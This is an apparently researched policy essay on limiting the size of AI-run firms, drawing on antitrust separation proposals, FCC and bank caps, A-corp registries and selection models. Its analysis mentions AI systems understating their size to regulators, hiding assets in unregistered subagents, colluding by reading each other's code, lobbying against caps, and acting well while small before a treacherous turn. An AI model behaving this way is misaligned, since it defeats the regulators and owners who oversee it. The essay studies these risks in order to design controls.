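On December 1, 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle, proposed a modern counterpart to Glass-Steagall that would separate companies that own AI infrastructure from companies that own AI systems. When asked about Amazon, which has its headquarters in her district, she said it would have to divest either its cloud computing business or its AI systems, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*.

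Jayapal's framework would also require federal charters and safety testing. A charter could give a regulator some of the power that bank regulators had over Wells Fargo. Jayapal sponsored a similar measure in 2021, a bill to stop the largest online platforms from owning businesses that competed with their own users. The House Judiciary Committee narrowly approved it, but the full House never voted on it.

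The French president, Emmanuel Macron, compared AI companies to Standard Oil in an interview with TIME (Walt (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron Defends His Legacy*). The comparison works better as an argument for new legislation than as a guide to what a court would do, because Standard Oil's offense was combining dozens of competing refiners under one owner, while the leading AI developers mostly built their own models. Macron could not order the breakup of an American company, although EU law lets the European Commission impose structural remedies.

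The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made a fuller case for separation in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe the industry as a stack of four layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones below it, and high fixed costs leave only a few companies in the lower layers. A company in two neighboring layers supplies its own competitors, and it can charge them more, give them worse service or copy their products. Narechania and Sitaraman propose remedies that American law has long applied to railroads, telephones and banks, including structural separation and rules on equal treatment.

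Anthropic faced such a conflict with Windsurf, a startup that sold an AI tool for programmers. Many of Windsurf's customers used Anthropic's models through the tool. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to its models. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Anthropic's executives said they wanted to avoid helping OpenAI, but that Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. OpenAI has a different conflict. Its startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models, which gives OpenAI a reason to favor Harvey over Harvey's competitors.

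Ramzanali and Rajan recommend a neutrality rule instead of a split. A developer could still sell its own applications but could not unreasonably discriminate against other companies that build on its models. This is close to equal access in the AT&T case and has the same weakness, because the developer would keep its motive to discriminate and outsiders would find it hard to detect slightly slower service.

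How much this matters depends on whether customers can go elsewhere, as it did with local telephone lines. Some experts think competition between developers will stop them from exploiting customers. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the industry could become a "serial monopoly," in which each leader exploits its customers for a few months before the next one overtakes it. That is possible, but frequent changes of leader also make it easier for a startup to find another supplier. The argument for separation is stronger for chips and cloud computing, where building a competing business takes years.

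### Integration, investment and China

Separation can make products more expensive. If one company has market power in cloud computing and another has it in models, each adds its own markup, a problem economists call double marginalization. Suppose customers would buy 100 − P units of an AI service at a price of P dollars, and the computing for each unit costs $20. The table shows the prices that would earn each company the most.

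| Ownership | Price | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns both | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| Two separate monopolies | $80 | 20 | $1,200 |
| Separate, with many competing clouds | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |

In the second case, the cloud company charges $60 for computing that costs it $20, and the model company adds another $20. Customers pay more, and the two companies together earn less. In the third case, competition keeps the price of computing at its cost, and separation does no harm. Legislators therefore face an awkward choice, because separation costs customers most when a layer has little competition, which is also when its owner can harm competitors most.

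Integration has technical advantages too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips and offer cloud services and models, so their engineers can fit each product to the others. Separate companies can do some of this by contract, but they may not want to share their plans with a supplier that also works for their competitors.

The objection about investment is more serious in the short run. Training new models costs a great deal, and Ramzanali and Rajan note that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing billions of dollars. Both rely on larger technology companies for money. Anthropic has raised billions from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and OpenAI has raised billions from Microsoft and Nvidia. Sanders's bill would force these investors to sell their stakes within 90 days. Other investors might buy them, but probably at a lower price, since they would know the sellers had no choice. Fewer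 would want shares if the government was about to take half the company. A milder law could let cloud companies keep minority stakes. They would then continue to fund developers, but would still have a reason to favor the ones they had invested in.

Opponents also warn that breaking up American companies would help China. Alibaba, for example, designs chips, runs a large cloud business, develops the Qwen models and owns huge online stores, and no American law could force it to separate these businesses. The Defense Department made a similar national security argument in both AT&T cases, and it helped AT&T keep its equipment business in 1956. But after the government broke up the company, other American inventors patented more. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that the United States needs competitive markets to keep its lead.

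The AT&T precedent is only partly reassuring because the extra patents came over eight years and the company had nearly two years to prepare for the split. If the contest with China depends on which country develops the best models in the next year or two, the disruption from a rushed separation could matter more than the innovation that might follow. This is a stronger argument against the 90-day deadline than against separation itself.

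### How AI-run firms could still grow

These proposals all restrict the ownership or lines of business of AI developers and their suppliers, but none limits what an AI-run firm may hold. Even for developers, the $200 million threshold in Sanders's bill only determines which companies must separate, and a company that met the five conditions could then grow to any size. An AI-run retailer would probably fall outside the bill because it would use AI models without developing or selling them. In that case, the bill wouldn't stop it from owning a thousand stores and reinvesting its profits.

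Under Sanders's bill, Anthropic could not own or finance a chain of shops managed by its Claude models. But another investor could own the chain and pay Anthropic to use Claude, which could keep making the same decisions about stock, prices and expansion. Claude could also manage thousands of other firms with different owners. Separation would stop a developer from favoring its own shops over competitors, but it would not reduce the resources that AI systems control.

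## What would a cap on an AI-run firm have to count, and who would check it?

Neither Sanders's bill nor Jayapal's framework would limit how much an AI-run firm may hold. Anyone drafting such a limit would have to decide what to measure, whether to set a fixed amount or a share, which AI systems count as one firm, and what happens to a firm that exceeds the limit. Two federal caps on media companies show why these choices matter. Courts twice threw out a limit on the size of cable companies because the evidence for it was too weak. A limit on owners of television stations lasted much longer, but a rule about counting households let some owners reach far more of the country than the limit appeared to allow.

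### Assets, revenue, computing power or agents

Assets are the most familiar measure. Firms already list them in their accounts, and the Federal Reserve used them to cap Wells Fargo's size. But an AI-run firm can control a lot while owning little. Luna's shop in San Francisco is leased, and a firm that rents computing power by the hour has no machines on its balance sheet. A limit on assets would also leave out money the firm manages for other people, as the Wells Fargo cap did.

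Revenue is harder to hide, because customers have their own records of what they paid. Sanders's bill uses it to decide which AI companies to cover. But revenue is a poor guide to what a firm can accumulate. A wholesaler that sells $1 billion of groceries at a 1 percent margin keeps $10 million, while a software company that sells $200 million at a 50 percent margin keeps $100 million. A firm can also shrink its revenue on paper by selling on commission. A shop that sells a supplier's $100 lamp and keeps $10 may be able to record $10 of revenue instead of $100.

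Computing power is closer to what worries advocates of a cap. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an AI agent cannot run without it, and that more of it lets an agent run more copies of itself, with more memory and more steps of reasoning. Cloud companies bill for computing by use, so a regulator could get the figures from them instead of trusting the firm. But a firm that owned a great deal of farmland might need very little computing. Many AI-run firms also use a developer's model over the internet, so the cap would have to include computing that others do on a firm's behalf. And as models become more efficient, the same amount of computing does more work, so someone would have to keep revising the limit.

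A limit on the number of agents would be the easiest to evade. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. This could count as one agent or eighteen, and the copies might last only a few minutes. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can already direct up to 100 subagents on a single task. A firm close to the limit could also give the same work to fewer, more capable agents.

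The FCC ran into the same problem with television. From 1941 it limited how many stations one owner could have, but a station in New York counted the same as one in a small town, so owners could use their whole allowance in the biggest cities. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft order that reviews this history, explains that the agency responded in 1985 by also capping the share of the country's households that one owner's stations could reach.

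Banks already face separate limits on deposits and liabilities when they merge. An AI-run firm could likewise face two limits, one on assets and one on computing power, including what it rents. A landowner with few computers would reach the asset limit, while a trading firm that rents its computers would reach the computing limit.

### A fixed amount or a share

A concentration limit, like the one on bank deposits, rises as the industry grows. The illustration below uses invented figures, in billions of dollars, to show how a 10 percent limit would work in a sector that quadruples every year. The firm starts with 5 percent of the sector's assets and grows at the same rate as the sector.

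| | Sector | Firm | Firm's share | Most the cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 5 | 5 percent | 10 |
| After 1 year | 400 | 20 | 5 percent | 40 |
| After 2 years | 1,600 | 80 | 5 percent | 160 |
| After 3 years | 6,400 | 320 | 5 percent | 640 |

The firm ends up with 64 times its starting assets and is no closer to the limit. In a shrinking sector, a firm could break the limit without growing if its competitors failed.

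A firm's share also depends on how the law defines the sector. An AI-run retailer could have 12 percent of AI-run retailing but a tiny fraction of retailing as a whole, so its lawyers would argue for the wider definition.

A fixed sum avoids both problems, but inflation makes it stricter over time, as Wells Fargo found. As a compromise, legislators could set the cap as a share of a total that grows slowly. The television cap was a share of American households, whose number changes little from year to year. For AI-run firms, the total could be national income. A cap of 0.01% of a $30 trillion economy would be $3 billion, and it would rise with prices but not with a boom confined to AI. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, however, the cap would rise too.

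### How often someone would have to check

Even a fixed limit can fail if the checks are too far apart. Suppose the limit is $1 billion and a firm doubles in size every six months. On the day of its annual check it holds $990 million, so it passes. Six months later it has $1.98 billion, and by the next check it has $3.96 billion, nearly four times the limit. In general,

size at the next check = size today × 2^(T/d),

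where T is the time between checks and d is the time the firm takes to double. For this illustration, the results are as follows.

| Time between checks | Firm's size at the next check |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $3.96 billion |
| 3 months | $1.40 billion |
| 1 month | $1.11 billion |
| 1 week | $1.02 billion |

Large firms rarely grow this fast for long, and quarterly figures were good enough for a bank. A regulator would not need to check every small business each week. A firm that doubles every six months quadruples in a year, so one with less than $250 million today will still be under a $1 billion limit a year from now. The law could require annual reports from firms below a quarter of the limit and monthly reports from larger ones. It would have to set a lower threshold for monthly reports if some firms grew faster.

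The FCC measured an owner's reach against the television cap only when it granted or transferred a station license, so the rule, like the deposit cap, exempted organic growth.

### Why courts rejected the cable cap

In 1992 Congress told the FCC to limit how many subscribers one cable company could have, so that a few large companies could not decide which channels survived. The FCC set the limit at 30 percent because it reasoned that a new channel needed a chance to reach about 40 percent of the market, and that 40 percent would be left if two companies with 30 percent each rejected it.

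Time Warner sued, and in 2001 the D.C. Circuit rejected the limit. The judges found no real evidence that two cable companies would act together to shut out a channel. If only one company turned a channel down, that company could have 60 percent of the market and still leave the 40 percent the channel needed. The FCC adopted the 30 percent limit again in 2007. Comcast sued, and in 2009 the same court struck it down because the agency had not properly considered competition from satellite and telephone companies.

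The court had treated the television cap much the same way in 2002. The limit was then 35 percent of households, and the judges concluded that the FCC had not shown that keeping it helped competition, local programming or diversity of opinion. They also rejected the argument that the FCC had to defer to Congress, which had told it to adopt that number. If Congress had wanted to stop the FCC from changing the limit, they wrote, "it need only have enshrined the 35% cap in the statute itself."

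An agency has to justify the number it picks, while Congress usually does not. Nobody had to defend the 10 percent deposit limit with data, although a former Federal Reserve official calls it arbitrary. Since nobody knows at what size an AI-run firm becomes dangerous, a regulator told only to choose a safe limit might well lose in court as the FCC did. (The cable companies had an extra advantage. Choosing which channels to carry is a form of speech, so the judges demanded stronger evidence than they would for a limit on shops.)

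### How the television cap came apart

The FCC and Congress changed the television cap many times, often to undo what the other had just done.

| Year | Limit for one owner | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC |
| 1984 | 12 stations | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations and 25 percent of households | FCC |
| 1996 | 35 percent of households | Congress |
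| 2003 | 45 percent of households | FCC |
| 2004 | 39 percent of households | Congress |

The limit was less strict than the percentages suggest. When the FCC began to measure households in 1985, stations on the UHF band had weaker reception than those on the VHF band, so it counted only half the households in a UHF station's market, a rule known as the UHF discount. Suppose an owner's VHF stations covered 9 percent of the country's households and its UHF stations covered another 60 percent. The FCC would count 9 plus 30, or 39 percent, although the stations covered 69 percent. An owner with only UHF stations could cover 78 percent and still be counted at 39.

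The reason for the discount disappeared in 2009, when full-power stations finished switching to digital signals, which UHF carries at least as well as VHF. The FCC (2016) abolished the discount and let existing groups that exceeded the cap without it keep their stations. In April 2017, under a new chairman, the FCC restored the discount, arguing that it could not remove the discount without also reconsidering the cap. A court dismissed a challenge the next year because the challengers lacked standing. In 2019 Nexstar, a large station owner, bought Tribune Media's stations and came to reach about 70 percent of households, according to a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website by an opponent of lifting the cap.

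A cap on AI-run firms would need conversion factors too. It might count an hour on an old chip as less than an hour on a new one, or give a lower weight to a business in which a person approves large purchases. Firms would design themselves around each factor and lobby to keep it after the reason for it was gone. Congress could guard against this by giving each factor an expiry date.

In March 2026 FCC staff approved Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of TEGNA, another station owner. The newsletter Antenna (2026) put the combined company's reach at about 54.5 percent even with the discount, so Nexstar needed a waiver of the cap. Law360's *DC Circ. Says It Won't Block FCC OK Of Nexstar-Tegna Deal* reported that the D.C. Circuit declined in July to block the approval, but by August a federal judge had halted the merger, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC removes TV broadcasters' market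 share cap*.

On August 6 the FCC (2026) voted two to one to repeal the cap and judge each deal separately. It had a fair point that the cap counted every household in a station's market, even though few of them may be watching. The draft order cites a figure from the broadcasters' own association that less than 10 percent of Americans were watching broadcast stations at any given minute of prime time in 2024. Networks can now also reach viewers through streaming.

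The FCC's power to repeal the cap is disputed. The 2004 law told the agency to "modify its rules" to set the limit at 39 percent, and the FCC argues that the power to modify rules includes the power to modify them again. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026), Gomez replies that the same law excluded the limit from the FCC's periodic reviews, forbade the agency to stop enforcing it and gave owners who exceeded it a deadline to sell stations. Tom DeLay, the former Republican House leader who helped negotiate the law, says the cap is a binding statute.

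Those provisions are hard to explain if the FCC could abolish the limit whenever it liked. Still, Congress kept the old wording two years after a court had told it how to make a number permanent. The courts will have to decide, and they are no longer required to defer to the FCC's reading of the law.

A coalition of unions and nonprofits, including the Writers Guild of America West and the advocacy group Free Press, has asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the FCC's repeal of the national TV ownership cap while it hears their case (Butts (2026), in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Two groups representing cable and other pay-TV companies have sued in the D.C. Circuit (Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*). Pay-TV companies pay to carry stations and expect larger owners to charge more. Unless a court intervenes,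 the repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027, under the final rule the FCC (2026) published in November.

A statute capping AI-run firms should therefore specify the number and state whether the regulator may change or waive it. The drawback is that the regulator could not relax the limit in an emergency, as the Federal Reserve did for Wells Fargo during the pandemic, unless the statute allowed short waivers that ended automatically.

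### Which AI systems count as one firm

The television cap's aggregation rule added together the stations of all parties under common control, and it also covered stakes held by an owner's shareholders, partners, officers and directors. Such a rule works because people and companies keep their identities, whereas an AI system can copy itself, combine with others or disappear.

Arbel and colleagues describe a hypothetical household AI assistant in 2030. Its copies bring in models from other developers, which consult an outside mapping service, and together they route the home's internet traffic through a defense contractor's network. When the FBI arrives months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorized the connection.

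Investigators would have trouble counting the agents involved, let alone determining which was responsible. If an agent makes an exact copy of itself, either one could claim to be the original. An agent's model, instructions and memory may be replaced one at a time until none of the originals remain. Models from several developers may work together so closely that they behave as one. Nobody can reliably read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, so observers have to judge by its behavior, which can mislead them.

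A cap could treat every business that uses the same model as one firm, but copies of a model can pursue conflicting aims. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen for the same traveler. The copies might cooperate or compete. A cap on everything Claude manages would also put thousands of unrelated shops under one limit, so a new shop could push all the others over it. If legislators feared that one model's flaws would spread across the economy, they could set a separate limit on the total each model manages and make the model's developer responsible for it.

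Grouping agents by their goals would come closest to what advocates care about, but no regulator could apply that test today. Grouping them by human owner is much easier, because people do not copy themselves or merge.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to identify themselves, and a sale of the company would take effect only once a public registry had recorded it. This would be a big change, because many states let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners, and the Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government.

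Digital certificates would show which acts were the company's.

1. The owner gives a managing AI system a secret digital key.
2. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. One might let an agent read the company's email, and another might let an agent spend up to $100.
3. An agent that wants to buy something presents its token. The seller checks it against the registry in a fraction of a second, and a purchase above the agent's limit fails, much like a card payment over a credit limit.
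4. The record of the transaction leads back to the company and its human owner.

Any act with a valid token is the company's act, so nobody has to decide how many agents are involved, and the company cannot escape liability by blaming a rogue subagent. Websites and banks already use this kind of technology to confirm identities.

Arbel and colleagues also expect each A-corp to develop consistent goals. The manager has a reason to share broad powers only with agents that share its goals, because any other agent could spend the company's money on something else. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI managers are good at judging and supervising other agents, and the AI chief executive that Anthropic appointed to discipline its shopkeeping agent was not good at this.

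Registering A-corps would help enforce a cap mainly by letting a regulator add up all those with the same human owner. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AI systems would create huge numbers of A-corps, since each registration costs money and splitting a business makes it harder to run. They note that AT&T never set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, but AT&T had no size limit to avoid. Under a $1 billion cap, the owner of a $3 billion firm would gladly pay to register four companies. The regulator would count them as one if they all had the same registered owner, but the registry alone would not reveal that the owner had recruited three friends to act as owners on paper. Standard Oil secretly ran companies that posed as its competitors.

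Tokens create another gap. An A-corp could give a second A-corp, with a different owner, a token that lets it spend the first one's money. The second would control resources it did not own, so the aggregation rule would have to treat a broad token as a form of control. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the registry could make the scope of each permission public, which would make such arrangements easier to find than private understandings between people.

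### What happens when a firm goes over

Under the 2004 law, an owner that passed 39 percent by acquiring a station license had two years to get back under the limit. That would be far too long for the firm in the earlier illustration, which would double four times in that period and reach sixteen times its original size. Even in the 90 days allowed by Sanders's bill, it would grow by about 40 percent.

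A regulator could instead freeze the firm at once, letting it pay its bills and replace its stock but not expand. If the firm were an A-corp, the registry could stop approving tokens for larger purchases. The firm would then have to get rid of the excess. Splitting off part of the business would not help if the same owners kept both parts, as happened with Standard Oil. Paying the excess to the human owners would be simpler and would take it out of the AI system's control. If they put the money into another AI-run firm, it would count again under the aggregation rule.

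Some firms would exceed the cap through no action of their own, for example because their land became more valuable. The television law exempted owners pushed over the limit by population growth. A cap meant to limit total resources could not exempt such gains altogether, but it could give these firms more time to sell.

The cap could also vary from firm to firm. Arbel and colleagues suggest in passing that voters might choose "licensing regimes that tie A-corps' size to their track records of trustworthiness," but they do not work out the details. One version might let a new A-corp hold up to $10 million, raise the limit to $100 million after two years of clean audits, and continue in steps. Like the conditions for ending the Wells Fargo freeze, this would reward cooperation with the regulator.

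However, a good record is weak evidence about the most dangerous systems. A system with harmful aims might behave well while it was small and misbehave once it was powerful enough. Arbel and colleagues discuss this danger, known as a treacherous turn, as an objection to A-corps in general. They answer that the law could confiscate a misbehaving company's assets, that a system which can prosper legally has less to gain from rebelling, and that other A-corps would have reason to help stop it. All three answers become less convincing as one company grows larger than the rest, so a licensing system would still need a hard cap at the top.

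The record would also belong to the company, not to the AI system that earned it. An owner could replace the model the day after the company's limit went up, or sell a company with a clean record to someone who wanted to skip the early steps. A size license would therefore need a review whenever the owner or the managing model changed, much as broadcasters need the FCC's approval to transfer a station license.

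### What registration would miss

The proposed registry would store each A-corp's owners, keys and permissions but not its accounts, so a regulator could not use it to check how much an A-corp held. To enforce a cap, banks, cloud companies and land registries would have to report what they held or supplied under each A-corp's registration number, much as banks already report interest payments to the tax authorities. These reports would be more reliable than the firm's own accounts, since an AI system pursuing growth would have a reason to understate the firm's size.

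Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, some agents would lie about who they were, and some businesses would prefer not to ask. A cap would make the problem worse by giving the fastest-growing firms a reason to avoid registering. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to register before taking significant actions, and require businesses to check that they had. A business that failed to check could share liability, and unregistered agents would lose access to banks and payment systems. They also mention a milder version limited to areas such as finance and health care, but it would not cover a chain of AI-run shops.

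The largest gap may be ordinary companies with a human manager in name only. The proposal adds no new checks on people acting for themselves. If an AI system made every decision and a person typed in the orders, a bank would see only a human customer. To detect this, a regulator would have to examine how the company made its decisions, which takes far more work than looking up a number in a registry.

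Other agents might have no owner that anyone could find. Fagan describes tax-preparation software that keeps running after its ownership becomes untraceable. If nobody could tax its income, it could undercut services that pay tax, and more owners would have reason to hide. Agents can also create other agents without a person's instructions, which leaves it unclear who owns the new ones. A firm near its limit could evade a cap in the same way, by sending money to agents it had created but never registered.

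Fagan proposes giving an ownerless agent to whoever first gains access to it and takes control, with a government bounty if the agent would not otherwise be worth claiming. The new owner would then be responsible for its taxes. Under a cap, the agent's assets would also count toward the new owner's total, so AI-run firms close to the limit would not want it, and the bounty would have to attract claimants who could take on the assets without exceeding the cap.

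An unregistered agent would find it hard to become a large conventional business. Arbel and colleagues argue that cloud companies would rather sell to an A-corp, which they can sue if it doesn't pay. Without a legal identity, the agent could not own a factory or enforce a contract. It would have fewer problems in a business that needs only digital money and rented machines, especially if some sellers didn't check who was buying.

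Those sellers could be abroad. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly serve criminals. He doubts that one country's rules would restrain them, since they could move to wherever the law was weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that the United States could make registration a condition of access to its customers and computing power. That would give the United States some control over a foreign firm's business there, but the firm could still grow without limit elsewhere unless other governments also adopted a cap.

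## Would a cap weaken the pressure on AI-run firms to keep growing?

A perfectly enforced cap would stop AI-run firms from growing past it. Advocates also want it to end the race in which firms that reinvest everything come to own nearly all AI-controlled capital. A cap would narrow the gap between fast and slow growers, but firms would still compete to reach the limit, and the agents that spread most might be those that run the most firms rather than the largest ones.

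### What changes at the limit

In the earlier example, two firms each earn 20 percent a year, and one pays out half its profit while the other reinvests all of it. The table shows the reinvesting firm's share of their combined capital if a law limited each firm to ten times its starting size and made it pay any excess to its human owners.

| Year | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 percent | 70 percent |
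| 20 | 85 percent | 60 percent |
| 25 | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 | 93 percent | 50 percent |

The reinvesting firm reaches the limit in its thirteenth year and the other firm in its twenty-fifth. From then on they are the same size, and neither can gain by reinvesting more.

A cap could also reduce defensive growth. An agent that only wants to keep one shop open still has to worry that a giant competitor could outbid it for its lease or sell below cost until the shop fails. A large reserve protects against this, but every firm has the same reason to build one, so the agent can never be sure its own is large enough. If no competitor may hold more than $1 billion, the reserve a cautious firm needs is also limited.

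### When a limit works better than a tax

Congress could tax large AI-run firms instead of capping them. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two methods for controlling any activity. A regulator that knew everything could choose a tax with the same result as a limit. The methods differ when the regulator is unsure how much the activity is worth to the firm. A tax then leaves the firm's size uncertain, while a limit fixes the size but may stop growth that would have been worth allowing. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring too few planes, so it is safer to order the planes directly.

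Applied to the size of a firm, his formula needs three numbers. Let c be how fast the value of further growth falls as the firm gets larger, d how fast the harm from further growth rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about what growth is worth. The advantage of a tax over a limit is then

σ²(c − d) / 2c².

The limit is better whenever d is greater than c, meaning that harm rises more steeply than the value of growth falls. Suppose c is 1 and the regulator's estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, so σ² is 4. The table shows each method's average loss compared with what a fully informed regulator could achieve.

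| How harm rises with size | Loss with a limit | Loss with a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Gently (d = 0.25) | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Steeply (d = 4) | 0.4 | 6.4 |

Advocates of a cap think harm rises steeply as an AI-run firm grows, so that a firm with a few shops is harmless but one rich enough to defy a court could be catastrophic. Weitzman suspected that planners who were unsure of the cost and benefit curves would often prefer limits as "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes." Uncertainty about the level of harm doesn't favor a tax, because it usually hurts both methods equally. If the firms with the most to gain from growth are also the most dangerous, the case for a limit is stronger, since those are the firms that would still grow under a tax.

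Nobody has measured how steeply the harm rises, though, and if it rises gently, a tax does better. Weitzman also noted that governments can use more complicated methods, such as a two-tier price. A tax that became almost prohibitive above $1 billion would work much like a cap, but a firm could exceed the threshold briefly in an emergency. Such a tax might fail against an agent that wanted size for its own sake, because the firms in Weitzman's model respond to a tax only to maximize profit.

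The comparison shifts toward the tax if the harm depends on the total held by all AI-run firms. The regulator's errors about different firms partly cancel out, and a tax lets the firms that make the best use of resources grow the most. With ten firms whose costs vary independently, the steep case above would favor the tax by 1.2 rather than the limit by 6.0. If all ten ran on the same model, their costs might rise and fall together, and the tax would then lose much of this advantage.

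Legislators might also consider letting small firms sell their unused allowance to large ones, as some pollution laws do. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, concludes that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the danger comes from any one firm becoming too powerful, one firm with $2 billion is more dangerous than two with $1 billion each, so trading would defeat the purpose of the cap.

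### Why selection would continue below the limit

In the earlier example, the reinvesting firm reaches the limit about twelve years before its competitor. If the market has room for only a few firms of that size, the fast growers may fill it, and a firm that pays its owner half its profit may never catch up. The cap limits how much each winner holds, but firms that reinvest everything are still the most likely to win.

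Under a size cap, the AI agents that spread most are those that run the most firms. If the law counted firms with the same owner together, the owner of a successful firm at the cap could not start a second one, but other investors could hire the same agent and copy the business. An agent whose firms quickly earned enough to attract these investors would spread faster than one that aimed for a modest profit.

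This reasoning treats the market as a form of natural selection, but people may have more control than that implies. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine* that whether to fear a superintelligent computer depends on whether it evolved through natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Dog breeders select for tameness, and AI developers could likewise withdraw models that seek too much power. But customers mostly pay for agents that make money, so developers may have little reason to do this unless the law requires it.

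An agent with an open-ended goal could also seek influence in forms the cap does not cover, much as Wells Fargo turned to fee income. A firm that earns 20 percent a year on assets capped at $1 billion has $200 million a year that it cannot add to those assets. Unless the law requires the firm to pay this money to its owners, the firm could spend it on advertising, secret research or favors for suppliers.

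A firm at the cap could also spend money on lobbying against it. A small firm would gain little from a higher cap, but for a firm that has reached it, lobbying might be the most profitable investment available. The largest banks had less reason to fight the deposit cap, because it didn't limit organic growth. Congress could restrict political spending by AI-run firms, but their human owners could still lobby on their behalf.

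### Whether many small firms could act as one

Forty firms with $1 billion each hold as much money as one firm with $40 billion, but whether they are as dangerous depends on their agents' goals. If all the agents have the same goal for the world, each can treat the other firms' money as almost as useful as its own firm's. If each agent's goal is for its own firm to prosper, their interests conflict even though they have the same kind of goal. Arbel and colleagues think both cases are possible.

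Even agents with conflicting interests can learn to cooperate at their customers' expense. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence of the same problem among German gasoline stations after 2017. They add that AI agents might be able to read each other's code. Suppose two firms would both profit from high prices, but each could earn more by undercutting the other. Each could run a program that keeps its price high only if the other firm's program is identical. Neither could then gain by switching to a program that undercuts. This could work even if the firms had never dealt with each other before.

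AI models do not always cooperate, however. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 study in which language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if neither cheats. But the models failed to coordinate in a game where both players wanted to make the same choice and disagreed about which one. A cap would probably make joint action harder than it is inside a single firm, but how much harder would depend on the models and on how well regulators policed collusion.

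### The model of self-copying machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how selection could go wrong even if no firm is large. In its model, AI software runs machines that can make either goods for people or more machines. Each machine copies its own software onto every machine it makes. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but they cannot rewrite the software.

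1. Production uses up machines, so each one has to make one replacement to keep their number steady. An ideal machine makes exactly one and devotes the rest of its output to goods for people.
2. A copying error creates a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself.
3. If buyers know exactly what the software does, the market can put such a low price on these machines that firms give them little electricity, and they die out.
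4. If buyers can only estimate how many copies a machine has made, they usually miss small deviations. The faulty machines get as much electricity as the others and multiply.
5. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each machine gets less as their number grows. In the end, each can only just replace itself and makes nothing for people.

Ely and Szentes prove that this is the only stable outcome unless buyers have perfect information. Suppose buyers' estimates can be wrong by up to 10 percent either way, with large errors rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). Buyers would detect a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself about 0.5 percent of the time. Even if people destroyed all its copies whenever that happened, its descendants would multiply by 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 in each generation. Buyers would detect a machine that makes 1.05 copies 12.5 percent of the time, so its descendants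 would die out under the same policy (1.05 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92).

We cannot tell from the theorem how long this takes. In the example, the machines that make 1.01 copies double in number about every 140 generations. If estimates were accurate to within 1 percent, even the fastest-spreading faulty machines would need about 14,000 generations to double. Imperfect monitoring could therefore give people a lot of time, depending on how long a generation lasts.

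A limit on each firm's size would not change the result, because the model already treats every firm as a single machine and assumes that large firms are no more efficient than small ones. A limit on the total number of machines would not help either if inspectors could not tell which ones to scrap. Faulty machines would still make up a growing share of those left, and people would still get fewer goods.

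The model leaves out some obvious defenses. People could erase the software on new machines and install a verified original, so that errors did not build up. The model also ends with electricity selling for nothing, but suppliers would presumably stop providing it long before then. The literal prediction is therefore implausible, but the model shows a real weakness in a cap on firm size. Selection acts on the software, which can spread through any number of small firms.

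### French firms with 49 employees

France provides evidence of how real firms behave near a size threshold. French law requires companies with 50 or more employees to set up a works council, which represents the staff, as well as a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Far more companies report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, concluded that many firms stay small to avoid these duties. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees reported the same number the next year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive, which is consistent with the law holding back some good firms. They invested more per worker, and their employees worked about 3.6 percent more hours a year than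 expected. This suggests that firms kept expanding in ways that did not count toward the threshold.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that many firms were lying about their size. They noted that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees.

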